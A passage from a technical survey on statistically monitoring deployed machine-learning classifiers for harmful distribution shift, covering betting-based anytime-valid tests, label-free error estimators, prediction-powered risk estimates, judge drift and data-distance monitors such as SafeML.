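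The theorem is still correct, because H₀ remains true until the running risk passes the limit. A lifetime average suits a contract that allows a set total number of errors, but someone deciding whether to keep using the classifier today needs to know its recent error.

### Restarted tests

Podkopaev and Ramdas point to a remedy that the statistician Gary Lorden published in 1971. The monitor starts a new test at every prediction, keeps all the earlier tests running, and warns when any of them detects a problem. A test that starts when the camera fails isn't slowed by good results from before the failure. With a stake of 1 against a risk of 17.5%, its wealth grows by about 13% per prediction and reaches 40 after about 30 predictions, compared with 3,333 for the lifetime average.

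Starting new tests speeds up detection, but each one is another chance of a false alarm, so a monitor that keeps starting them at the same level will usually give one eventually. Lorden's guarantee therefore covers the average run length, the average number of predictions before a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each test has a false alarm probability of at most δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ. At δ = 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 predictions, so restarted tests need a much smaller δ. If a classifier makes 1,000 predictions a day and its monitor may give one false alarm a year on average, the tests need δ = 1/365,000. A test that starts at the camera failure then has to reach a wealth of 365,000, which takes about 100 predictions, more than 30 but still far fewer than 3,333.

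In Lorden's procedure, a warning requires enough evidence from a single test. *E-detectors* (2022) describes a monitor that instead adds up the wealth of all the tests and warns when the total reaches 1/δ. The total reaches this level no later than the largest single wealth does, and often sooner. If all the tests use the same stake, the monitor can store just the total. At each step, it adds 1 to the total for the new test, then multiplies the result by 1 + λ(Z − m).

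This rule gives the guarantee because the total grows by at most 1 per prediction on average while the risk stays within the limit. The expected total at a false alarm is therefore at most the expected number of predictions up to then. The total is at least 1/δ when the monitor warns, so the average run length must be at least 1/δ.

Restarted tests of this kind need a known limit. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, compare early data with recent data instead. The monitor computes one anytime-valid bound from the first prediction forward and, at each new prediction, another from the latest loss backward. It warns of a harmful shift when the lower bound on the recent risk exceeds the upper bound on the earlier risk. Once the record before the shift is long enough to estimate the earlier risk well, a longer record does not increase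 their bound on the expected delay. The delay depends mainly on the size of the change, and in their simulations it was inversely proportional to the square of that size. If each bound has an error probability of α, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2.

*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) drops the backward bounds and starts a new forward bound at every step. This roughly doubles the guaranteed run length, to 1/α, and permits dependent data. Both approaches require a lot of computation as the number of bounds grows, but a monitor can reduce this by starting new bounds less often, for example once a day.

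Shekhar and Ramdas also explain how to restart tests while keeping the lifetime limit on false alarms. The n-th test gets a share 6/(π²n²) of the permitted false-alarm probability, and these shares add up to 1. Later tests therefore need stronger evidence, so the detection delay grows without limit as the monitor ages. In the camera example, however, the fault is large enough that the monitor can keep the lifetime guarantee and still warn reasonably promptly. With 2.5% to divide among all the tests, a test that starts after 10,000 predictions needs about 180 more to detect the fault, and one that starts after ten million needs about 290.

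Restarting changes what counts as a false alarm. If fog raises the error to 40% for one day and then lifts, a restarted test will probably warn, even though the lifetime average never comes near 17.5%. This warning is correct for the driver of a car, but for a company that has to meet a requirement on the average error over a year, it is a false alarm that the guarantee on restarted tests doesn't cover.

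### Betting on the present risk

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the running risk with the risk at each step. Its null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given everything seen so far, never exceeds a fixed limit. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability that a single betting process ever raises a false alarm, even if the data are dependent.

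Testing the present risk doesn't by itself remove the delay. If the monitor bets against 17.5% with a constant stake of 1 while the true error is 10%, its wealth shrinks so much over 10,000 predictions that it then needs about 9,000 predictions at 40% error to recover, a longer delay than with the running average. Timans and colleagues find more generally that the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the time before the shift.

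Their experiments use a more conservative stake, which depends on the average and variance of past losses and is zero whenever that average is at or below the limit. A monitor with this rule doesn't lose its wealth during the good period. But if it averages over the whole history, it places no bets until that average exceeds the limit, which again takes about 3,333 predictions in the camera example. The remedy is to average over a sliding window of only the most recent losses.

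The guarantee still holds if the window affects only the stakes, because each stake depends only on past losses. A window that also discards old betting gains and losses effectively restarts the test, so Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms over the whole time the monitor runs.

In one experiment, the monitored program had to separate ordinary photographs from outliers, which were pictures of house numbers. The share of outliers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. The limit on the total error and the permitted false alarm rate over the run were both 10%. The researchers monitored about a hundred settings of the program, with one labelled image per step, and repeated the test 50 times. The table shows the average number of steps from when the true risk passed the limit to the warning, with the percentage of settings that had too many false alarms in brackets.

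| Monitor | Whole history | Last 200 steps | Last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average observed loss, with no margin | 408 (4%) | 180 (4%) | 77 (71%) |
| Betting | 563 (0%) | 355 (0%) | 349 (0%) |
| Empirical-Bernstein test | 807 (0%) | 831 (0%) | 833 (0%) |

The plain average warned soonest, but with a short window it gave too many false alarms in most settings. Betting was slower and had no false alarms in any of these tests. The empirical-Bernstein test, which resembles one of the bounds Podkopaev and Ramdas used, was the slowest of the three. Its stakes shrink over time regardless of recent losses, which probably explains why a window didn't help it here.

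Betting also beat the empirical-Bernstein test on satellite images, where a classifier trained on pictures from 2002 to 2012 had to identify land use from 2013 to 2017. With the whole history, the average delay was 262 steps for betting and 324 for the empirical-Bernstein test. The effect of a window was clearest on data from a ship's gas turbine that slowly wore out, where betting took 1,416 steps on average with the whole history and 419 with a window of 200. The plain average took 1,373 steps with the whole history. Such a small difference from betting would be expected if the monitor places no bets until the average has crossed the limit.

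When the user cares about present performance, these results favour betting with a window rather than a lifetime average, but they don't settle how long the window should be. A short window reacts quickly but estimates the recent risk from few losses, and the best length depends on how suddenly the data change, which the user rarely knows beforehand. The false alarm guarantee applies to each setting separately, so it doesn't cover a user who watches all hundred and keeps switching to whichever looks best.

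*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the running-risk test to models that keep adapting to incoming data after deployment.

### Silence is weak evidence of safety

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect anything. A betting monitor that always stakes nothing keeps a wealth of 1, so it meets the limit but never warns. The paper proves that, for the class of models it studies, some betting monitor warns at least as early as any other monitor with the same false alarm limit. Using betting therefore doesn't have to delay warnings in that setting, but designers still have to choose good stakes.

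Even with ideal stakes, a monitor can't detect a small excess quickly. Suppose the alarm line is 17.5%, the error is above it from the first prediction, and the monitor must reach a wealth of 40 to give a warning. With the best constant stake, the average time to a warning is about 26 predictions at an error of 40%, about 1,800 at 20%, and about 43,000 at 18%. A run of 1,000 predictions without a warning is therefore good evidence against a large and lasting failure, but only weak evidence against an error just above the line.

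The monitor also needs the true labels, so any delay in getting them delays the warning further. If a classifier makes 1,000 predictions a day and the labels arrive a month later, it makes about 30,000 more predictions before a fault first affects the measured error. Missing labels can also bias the measured error. For example, if doctors check only the scans that a classifier marks as suspicious, the cases of disease it misses are rarely included in the average.

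The loss must be bounded because otherwise no finite sample can rule out a rare loss large enough to dominate the average. This excludes the logarithmic loss, which is infinite when a model gives the true label zero probability. The restriction is mild for classifiers, since error rates and many other common losses are bounded.

A user who worries more about missed failures than about false alarms can have the monitor warn unless the data show that the risk is low enough, rather than only when they show that it is too high. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes recent monitors of this kind, which keep an anytime-valid *upper* bound on the risk and switch to a fallback when that bound is too high. Such a monitor can also switch when the model is safe, because there are too few labels to prove it. At the start of deployment, with no labels,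 the upper bound on an error rate is 100%.

Timans and colleagues show that, if the data always come from one distribution, a betting test can establish that the risk is below the limit, and the conclusion then holds for all later predictions. If the distribution may change, this evidence of safety can become outdated, so the monitor has to keep collecting labels.

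## Monitoring average error when labels are few or missing

Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor needs a steady supply of true labels, which often arrive late. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer reports it, a subscription service learns that a user has left only after a period of inactivity, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. Other labels, such as a specialist's reading of a medical scan, are available at once but expensive.

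Some researchers replace the true losses with estimates computed from the inputs alone. Others collect a few true labels and use them to correct many machine-made ones. Both groups keep the earlier alarm rule, which compares an anytime-valid lower bound on the error since deployment with an upper bound on the error before it. But without true labels, the limit on false alarms holds only under an assumption about how the model's errors will change, and nobody can check that assumption.

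### A second model that estimates the errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. The estimator only has to give higher values to most cases with large errors than to cases with small ones, even if the values themselves are inaccurate. Separating large errors from small ones can be easier than the original task if the deployed model fails mainly in one recognizable group of cases.

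Suppose a company estimates home values from size, age and location, and learns the sale prices months later. It would monitor its estimates with these steps.

1. Train the error estimator on half of the labelled examples kept aside.
2. On the other half, choose two thresholds. One separates high true errors from low ones, and the other sets the estimated error above which the monitor flags a case. Consider only pairs of thresholds for which fewer than 20% of flagged cases have a low true error, and choose the pair that flags the largest share of the high errors.
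3. After deployment, track the share of all cases so far that the monitor has flagged.
4. Subtract the share of cases that it flagged wrongly in calibration, along with statistical margins. The result is a lower bound on the share of cases with high errors.
5. Warn if this bound exceeds an upper bound on the share of high errors before deployment, plus the tolerance.

Suppose 18% of the valuations in calibration were badly wrong, and the estimator has learned to flag farmhouses, which make up 10% of homes. Farmhouses with bad valuations are 9% of all homes, and wrongly flagged farmhouses are 1%. The monitor misses the other 9% of homes with bad valuations because they are not farmhouses. If farmhouses later make up 30% of homes, the monitor subtracts the 1% wrongly flagged in calibration and, ignoring the margins, calculates that at least 29% of valuations are badly wrong. This is above 18%,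 so it warns.

The reasoning behind the fourth step is short. Let E be the true error and q the threshold for a high error. Let Pₜ be the average probability over production up to time t, and P₀ the probability before deployment. Then

Pₜ(E > q) ≥ Pₜ(flagged and E > q) = Pₜ(flagged) − Pₜ(flagged and E ≤ q) ≥ Pₜ(flagged) − P₀(flagged and E ≤ q).

The first inequality leaves out the high errors that the monitor misses. The last one requires that wrong flags never make up a larger share of all cases in production than they did before deployment. If this condition holds, the method limits the probability that the monitor ever gives a false alarm.

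Leaving out the missed errors makes this test insensitive. In the example, the monitor can't warn until the share of flagged homes passes 19%. Amoukou and colleagues therefore add a second test, which compares the lower bound with the share of cases flagged *correctly* in calibration, here 9%. The wrong flags then cancel out, and the monitor warns once the flagged share has clearly risen above its old value of 10%. The second test detects more, but its guarantee covers only the high errors the estimator flags. If the estimator starts catching errors it used to miss, the test can warn even though the total share of high errors is unchanged.

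### Tests on house prices, loans and incomes

The main experiments use the second test. In the first group of experiments, Amoukou and colleagues used data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit applications and health. They removed part of the training data, such as 80% of the cases with a low value of one feature, so that the model would do badly on those cases. They then gradually reintroduced the cases in production, which produced 7,273 shifts. They counted a shift as harmful if the same test would have warned when given the true errors.

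The second group used US census data. The researchers took a model trained on one state's 2014 data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and tested it on data from other states and from later years up to 2018. The table compares their method with a simpler one that puts the estimated errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of the average.

| Data | Quantity tracked | Harmful shifts caught | Warnings that were false |
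|---|---|---|---|
| Four datasets, artificial shifts | Share of high errors | 83% | 11% |
| Four datasets, artificial shifts | Average estimated error | 67% | 41% |
| Census, natural shifts | Share of high errors | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census, natural shifts | Average estimated error | 1% | 19% |

Tracking the share of high errors works better than the simpler method, even with poor estimators. In the four-dataset tests, the estimators explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. On the census data, its warning came an average of 427 cases after the shift, compared with 1,645 for the simpler method. However, it missed about half of the harmful natural shifts. The last column gives the share of warnings that were false, which the theorem does not bound.

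Some other label-free monitors, such as the earlier method Detectron, look for disagreement between classifiers. Detectron trains a new classifier to agree with the deployed one on the training data and disagree with it on new data. Strong disagreement suggests that the training data do not determine the correct labels for the new inputs. But the deployed classifier may still label those inputs correctly, in which case the warning is false. With 2,000 production cases from the health data, Detectron caught 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its warnings were false. The method of Amoukou and colleagues caught 40% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its warnings were false.

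The monitor in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) draws many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and warns if the largest disagreement with the model's predictions is unusually high. This avoids training a new classifier for each check. If the data haven't changed, the false alarm rate per check is about the level the user chooses. If the data have changed, the method's guarantees also require assumptions about the shift.

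### When the error estimator is wrong

Amoukou and colleagues' assumption held in only about half of the shifts they tested. They argue that this hardly matters, because the excess of wrong flags was often less than one percentage point of all cases. But with a tolerance of zero, as in their experiments, the second test will eventually warn about any lasting rise in the flagged share, even a rise of half a percentage point made up entirely of wrong flags. A tolerance larger than the excess would prevent such false alarms, but the user can't measure the excess without labels.

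Larger failures are possible too. The table continues the example of the home valuations, again without statistical margins.

| Situation | Flagged homes | Estimated minimum of bad valuations | Actual bad valuations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 10% | 9% | 18% | No warning |
| Farmhouses triple | 30% | 29% | 34% | Correct warning |
| Other homes lose value | 10% | 9% | 54% | Missed shift |
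| Farmhouses triple and become easy to value | 30% | 29% | 10% | False alarm |

In the third situation, a rise in interest rates lowers the prices of ordinary homes, and the model now values half of them badly. The estimator gives these homes the same low error estimates as before, because their size, age and location haven't changed and it learned from the model's earlier errors. The assumption still holds, because wrong flags remain at 1%, but it only protects the company from false alarms. In the last situation, farmhouses become as easy to value as other homes. Wrong flags rise from 1% to 27%, so the assumption fails, and the monitor warns even though the valuations have improved.

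No estimator that uses the same inputs can solve the third problem. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, 2022) prove that labelled data from before a shift and unlabelled data from after it are not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy. This also requires assumptions about the shift that fix how labels now depend on inputs. Their method, which estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on a range of image and text data, but they stress that it must fail under some shifts. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) found the same limit in an experiment on risk decisions. When the relation between inputs and labels changed but the inputs didn't, its label-free indicators detected the change in 0% of cases.

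The same change in a model's inputs can have different causes. Leest and colleagues consider a music service that predicts which users will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros. One method estimates the model's performance by giving more weight to past users who resemble the present ones. On a performance scale from 0 to 1, its estimate was off by 0.01 when people listened less and by 0.16 when the database failed. A second method, which assumes that only the recording has changed, was off by 0.41 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. An engineer who knew the cause could pick the right method, but the listening figures alone don't show the cause.

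### Models that keep adapting

Some models keep adjusting to unlabelled inputs after deployment, for example by changing their parameters to make their predictions more confident. This can help with noisy images, but it can also make a model give every image the same label. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues extend label-free monitoring to such models. They compare the average risk of the model's successive versions, each measured while it was in use, with the risk of the original model.

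The monitor uses the model's own uncertainty (1 minus the probability of its most probable label) instead of a trained error estimator, and flags predictions with high uncertainty. Because adaptation can lower all the uncertainties at once, a fixed threshold would soon flag too few cases. After each update, the monitor therefore runs the new version of the model on the original labelled calibration set and chooses a new threshold.

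Schirmer and colleagues also weaken the assumption. The share of wrong flags may exceed its calibration value by as much as the share of high-loss cases that the monitor misses. When farmhouses triple in the example, wrong flags also triple, from 1% to 3%, so the stricter assumption fails even though the warning is correct. The weaker one allows up to 8%, because the monitor misses 7% of homes with bad valuations. For error rates, the estimated minimum is correct exactly when the weaker assumption holds, so no looser condition would be enough.

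The theorem covers average loss as well as the share of high losses. For example, if at least 20% of cases have a loss above 0.5, the average loss is at least 0.1. Converting the share to an average in this way loosens the bound for losses that can take many values, and is unnecessary for a simple error rate.

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 20% limit on false alarms over the monitor's life, the monitor warned within 25 batches of 32 images when heavy noise suddenly appeared in photographs. It also detected a rise in errors on school portraits from later decades. It gave no warning on unchanged photographs or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. When the researchers made a model collapse by letting it adapt too fast, the monitor detected the collapse even though it relied on that model's own uncertainty.

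The same experiments tested a version of Amoukou and colleagues' bound. It missed the heavy noise for three of five models, and its assumption did not hold in nearly every realistic setting. But this version used the model's uncertainty instead of a trained error estimator, and the original method was not designed for models that adapt, so these results are weak evidence of how the original performs in its intended use.

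The new assumption sometimes failed too. It failed throughout for a non-adapting model under heavy noise, because its threshold never changed. For methods that adapt only the model's last layer, the uncertainty separated right and wrong predictions so poorly that the monitor missed severe shifts. The bound improved when the researchers replaced uncertainty with the image's distance from the typical example of its nearest class. They could discover these problems because they had the true labels, and they acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labels. They leave a label-free check to future work.

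### Synthetic labels and their correction

Zhang, Cai and colleagues avoid this assumption by requiring a few true labels. Their method, from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, uses a labelling model to give every input a synthetic label. The labelling model can be a larger network, a language model or sometimes the monitored model itself. At each step, the monitor estimates the present risk as

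R̂ = ηA + B − ηC,

where A is the average loss on the unlabelled inputs, measured against their synthetic labels. B is the average loss on the labelled inputs, measured against their true labels, and C is the average loss on those same inputs, measured against synthetic labels. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels.

Suppose A is 12%, B is 20% and C is 14%. With full reliance on the synthetic labels (η = 1), the estimate is 12 + 20 − 14 = 18%. On the labelled inputs, the synthetic labels understate the loss by 6 percentage points, so the monitor adds 6 points to the 12% it measured on the unlabelled inputs. With η = 0.5, the estimate is 19%. With η = 0, the monitor does not use the synthetic labels, so the estimate is 20%.

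The estimate is unbiased however bad the synthetic labels are. The labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, so A and C have the same expected value, s. If the true risk is R, the expected estimate is ηs + R − ηs = R. The monitor must compute η from earlier data only. If η depended on the current A and C, ηA and ηC might not cancel on average, which could bias the estimate up or down.

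Good synthetic labels make the estimate less variable, which tightens the lower bound on the running risk. With n labelled and N unlabelled inputs per step, the variance is smallest at

η* = Cov(true loss, synthetic loss) / [(1 + n/N) Var(synthetic loss)].

For example, suppose the true labels show an error in 18% of cases, the synthetic labels show one in 12%, and both show one in 10%. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, η* is about 0.7. The variance is then 37% lower than with the true label alone, about what 1.6 true labels per step would give. If the synthetic losses are unrelated to the true ones, η* is zero. In practice, Zhang and colleagues estimate η* from the last 60 steps.

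The synthetic labels also widen the range of the loss estimates, which loosens the bound. A true loss lies between 0 and 1, but at η = 1 a single estimate can lie between −1 and 2. The monitor warns sooner only if the synthetic labels reduce variance enough to outweigh the wider range.

### Images, exam questions and radio signals

In the main experiments, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step and had a 25% limit on false alarms over its lifetime. In the first task, it monitored an image classifier as noise in the images gradually increased, and a much deeper network served as the labelling model. In the second, it monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on questions from medical, general-knowledge and other tests. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions that Qwen2-VL-2B could not answer. The table gives approximate step numbers.

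| Task | Running risk passes the limit | Warning with synthetic labels | Warning with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Language model | 280 | 500 | 530 |

The synthetic labels shortened the delay by about 20% for images and 12% for the language model. A better labelling model helped more. With GPT-4.1, the warning on the language model came at step 450, shortening the delay by about a third. With the smallest labelling model, it came at step 509, or 528 if the monitor always relied fully on the synthetic labels. In a separate test without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every step.

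These gains are useful but moderate. The language model's monitor had still used about 500 true labels by the time of the warning. A reduction from 530 to 450 labels may be worthwhile for a hospital that pays a specialist for each one, but the hospital would still need a regular labelling budget.

The label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues never warned in the image test. This supports the case for collecting some labels, but the test used a fixed classifier, and the monitor was designed for models that adapt. Schirmer and colleagues had already found that its threshold worked less well without adaptation.

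A monitored model can also provide its own synthetic labels, but this doesn't work for every loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the synthetic loss is always zero because the model's labels match its predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a squared loss, which also depends on the model's confidence. On images, the self-labelled monitor warned at about step 760, compared with 790 for the monitor that used only true labels.

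They used the same approach in a simulated radio network, where a base station with 16 antennas receives signals from one device. The station estimates the statistics of the radio channel once, from 500 known symbols. As the device moves, these statistics become outdated and the station makes more decoding errors. Estimating them again uses transmission time and computing power, so the station should do so only when it is worthwhile. In each block of transmissions, one additional known symbol provided a true label and 32 data symbols provided unlabelled inputs. The monitor warned earlier on average than one that used only the known symbols, both when the channel drifted steadily and when it changed back and forth. This task suits the method well because the sender can produce a true label at any time by transmitting a symbol the receiver already knows.

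Zhang and colleagues call their guarantee assumption-free, and it assumes nothing about the quality of the synthetic labels or the type of shift. But the labelled inputs must be a random sample of the current ones. Otherwise A and C no longer have the same expected value, and the correction can be wrong.

### A judge that changes

The labels also have to be correct. Companies often use a strong language model to grade another model's answers and treat the grades as true labels. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, points out that the grades can fall because the grading model has changed, for example after an unannounced update, even though the monitored product is as good as before.

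To separate the two causes, Li sets aside a fixed collection of human-graded answers, and the current judge regrades some of them at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so a change in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge. A second anytime-valid test monitors this gap. If this test warns before the main monitor does, or within a set number of steps afterwards, the system attributes the problem to the judge.

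When the judge changed from one version of Gemini to another, the system identified the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter grading instructions, the system did so in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. The judge has to regrade the human-graded answers often enough to reveal a change in the judge before the main monitor wrongly identifies the product as the cause. A real decline in the product can also go unreported if the judge changes at about the same time, because the rule then identifies only the judge as the cause.

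### Expensive labels and labels that do not exist yet

Zhang and colleagues object that label-free guarantees require assumptions that are "difficult to validate", and that label-free monitors typically need many samples. The evidence supports the first objection. Amoukou and colleagues found that their assumption failed in about half of their tests, and Schirmer and colleagues needed true labels to detect when theirs failed. The second objection depends more on the setting, since one label-free monitor detected heavy noise within 25 batches.

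Label-free methods, however, address cases where even a few labels can't be obtained in time. A hospital can pay a specialist to read a scan today, but a lender has to wait for the outcome of a loan that runs until next year. Zhang and colleagues extend their method to labels that arrive only at some steps, and use the bound of Schirmer and colleagues for the steps without labels, so those steps again depend on the label-free assumption.

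The choice therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can obtain true labels now. If so, a small random sample of them gives a much more reliable guarantee than any amount of unlabelled data. If not, a label-free monitor can still give an early sign of trouble, as long as new errors resemble old ones. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), on monitoring medical AI, similarly argues that such monitors can flag a possible change in performance but can't measure its size without labels.

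Sometimes an approximate label is available sooner. The valuation company can't observe next year's sale prices, but it could pay surveyors to value a random sample of homes each week. This would probably reveal the fall in the prices of ordinary homes that the error estimator missed. The company would then rely on the surveyors' judgement and would have to compare their valuations with the sale prices once those arrived.

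## Traffic-sign and content-safety classifiers: watching the data instead of the error

When a car misreads a speed limit, the correct label is rarely available afterwards, and people can check only a small share of the messages that an automatic filter screens. With so few true labels, engineers often monitor the incoming data and raise an alarm when it no longer resembles trusted data, usually the training set. This method doesn't measure the loss, or estimate it as Amoukou and colleagues do. An alarm means the data has changed, and someone still has to check whether the classifier is making more errors.

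*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, justifies monitoring the data on the grounds that neural networks tend to perform well on data from the training distribution and worse on other data. It adds that safety authorities such as EASA, the European aviation regulator, have stressed the need for this kind of monitoring.

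### The distance between old and new data

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, proposed a monitor that works with any classifier. It has five steps.

1. Before deployment, store the distribution of every input feature within each class of the trusted, labelled data.
2. During use, collect new inputs in a buffer.
3. Group the buffered inputs by the class that the classifier gives them, since nobody knows their true classes.
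4. Within each group, measure the distance between the new distribution and the stored one.
5. Accept the classifier's outputs if the distance is small. If it is large, switch to another method or ask a person to take over.

When images are grouped by predicted class, some errors increase the measured distance from the trusted images. If the classifier labels 80 km/h signs as 60 km/h signs, the images in the 60 km/h group will look less like the trusted 60 km/h images.

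One of the distances in SafeML is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, or KS distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_trusted(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of values that are at most x. Suppose five trusted images have an average brightness of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and five new ones have 35, 52, 58, 70 and 80.

| Brightness at most | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
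|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted images | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| New images | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Gap | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The largest gap is 60 percentage points, so D = 0.6. Although large, this gap is weak evidence of a change, because two samples of five from the same distribution differ by at least this much about 36% of the time. Even with 15 new values and a very large trusted set, the distance exceeds 0.34 by chance in about one comparison in 20. The buffer therefore has to be fairly large, so it takes time to fill.

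The KS distance can't exceed 1, so it stops growing once the two sets no longer overlap. The Wasserstein distance keeps growing as the sets move farther apart. For a single feature, it is the area between the two cumulative curves, which in the example is 19 units of brightness.

Aslansefat and colleagues link distance to accuracy by starting from the error of a classifier that separates two classes at a threshold. If the two classes are equally common, the lowest possible error is (1 − D)/2, where D is the KS distance between them. A larger distance here means fewer errors, because classes that lie far apart are easier to separate. SafeML instead measures the distance between old and new data of the same class, and treats a larger distance as a sign of more errors. The formula doesn't support that step, so the case for SafeML rests on experiments. In an early experiment on artificial data,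 two of the five distances led to large overestimates of a simple linear classifier's accuracy.

### Traffic signs

A year later, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues (2021) published a version for images in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*. They used a network that recognized 43 kinds of German traffic sign with 98% accuracy. They compared new images with trusted ones pixel by pixel, using 900 pixels in each of three colours, and discarded any distance with a p-value of 0.05 or more. The p-value is the chance of a distance at least that large if nothing has changed. Even with this filter, about 135 of the 2,700 pixel values would pass by chance if none had changed.

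The system accepts the classifier's output when confidence is high, collects more data when confidence is slightly too low, and asks the driver to decide when confidence is far too low. The researchers acknowledge that the buffer may react too slowly to a sudden change and that the driver may not have enough time.

In three of five safety-critical classes, the Wasserstein distance gave the most accurate estimate of the classifier's true accuracy. The evidence that it would make a useful alarm is weaker. The network misread 15 of 450 signs showing a 60 km/h limit, and the buffer also held 15 images. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) compared the misread images with random training images. On the road, about every second buffer of 15 such signs would contain one misread image, and the correctly read ones would dilute its effect on the distance.

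Neither version of SafeML included a way to choose the buffer size or the alarm threshold. Farhad and colleagues calculated the buffer size from the number of samples needed to detect a difference of a given size, and based the threshold on the distance between misclassified examples and the training data. In a driving simulator, where a classifier rated how dangerous a car's driving was, the buffer held 120 frames, or four seconds. For one classifier, the average KS distance from the training data was 0.019 for correctly classified frames and 0.083 for misclassified ones.

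However, their test of the alarms used only batches in which at least 80% of the frames were classified correctly and batches in which every frame was wrong. Even so, the monitor performed much worse with dangerous drivers than with moderate ones. On traffic signs, the distances completely separated right answers from wrong ones, but the researchers had left one kind of sign out of the training data, and most of the wrong answers concerned that sign. This shows that the monitor can detect an unfamiliar object, which is easier than detecting an error on a familiar one.

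*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) reports that later work has extended SafeML to other kinds of data and that a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning cites it. *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that choosing thresholds is still difficult, and SafeML's documentation leaves the choice to experts on each application.

A conventional threshold can give many false alarms when batches are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records that never changed. The population stability index, a common measure, compares the share of values in each of ten ranges. With its standard threshold and 50 records a day, it gave a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it gave false alarms on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 it gave none. The KS test gave a false alarm on fewer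 than one day in 30 at every batch size.

### Learning what haze does to accuracy

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, point out that unfamiliar data are not always dangerous. Their monitor therefore learns which changes in an image reduce accuracy. They built one for a classifier of speed-limit signs.

1. Take 4,110 labelled images of seven speed limits and add haze and blur, each at five strengths including zero. This gives 25 datasets with 102,750 images in total.
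2. Measure the classifier's accuracy on each dataset.
3. Label every image by the accuracy on its dataset: "normal operation" for 70% or more, "reduced speed" for 40% to 70%, and "stop or hand over control" for less than 40%.
4. Train a second network to predict this label from the image alone.

To add haze of strength ε, they move each pixel's colour x towards a fixed haze colour C, using x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC. The classifier was 98% accurate on clean images. Its accuracy stayed at 70% or more on 15 of the 25 datasets, fell to between 40% and 70% on seven, and below 40% on three.

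The monitor predicted the right label for 92% of test images, well above the 60% it would have scored by always answering "normal operation". But the researchers split the degraded images into training and test sets at random, so the training set probably contained other versions of the test photographs, which would make the test easier. The overall figure could also hide serious misses, because only 12% of images belonged in the "stop" category. A monitor could miss half of those and still reach 92%.

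This monitor needs only one image, but its warning is about average accuracy across images with the same level of haze. If the classifier gets 65% of those images right, all of them still get the label "reduced speed", including the ones it classifies correctly. The method offers no guarantee on misses or false alarms.

The limits of 70% and 40% are illustrative, and misreading three signs in ten could hardly count as normal for a real car. Vardal and colleagues note that different limits could lead to more missed risks or more false warnings. They suggest requiring several high-risk images before a warning, which would reduce false warnings but delay the response. The monitor also covers only uniform haze and blur, so it may not react to mud on half the lens.

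### A sliding window of safety scores

Companies use classifiers to label unsafe text sent to or produced by a language model. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor on four of them: DeBERTa and Text-Moderation (86 million parameters each), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Each classifier gives a text a score between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the text is unsafe.

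The monitor stores the first 100 scores as a reference. After each new text, it computes the KS distance between the latest 100 scores and the reference, and warns if the distance exceeds the alarm threshold. If every new text scores higher than every reference score, each one raises the distance by about 0.01, so a threshold of 0.29 triggers a warning after about 30 texts.

Leong set the threshold by running the monitor on 50 simulated streams of harmless text, recording the largest distance in each, and taking the 97th percentile of these 50 values. With only 50 streams, the threshold depends heavily on the few largest values. Römer and colleagues used the same idea when they ranked the highest score from each successful robot run.

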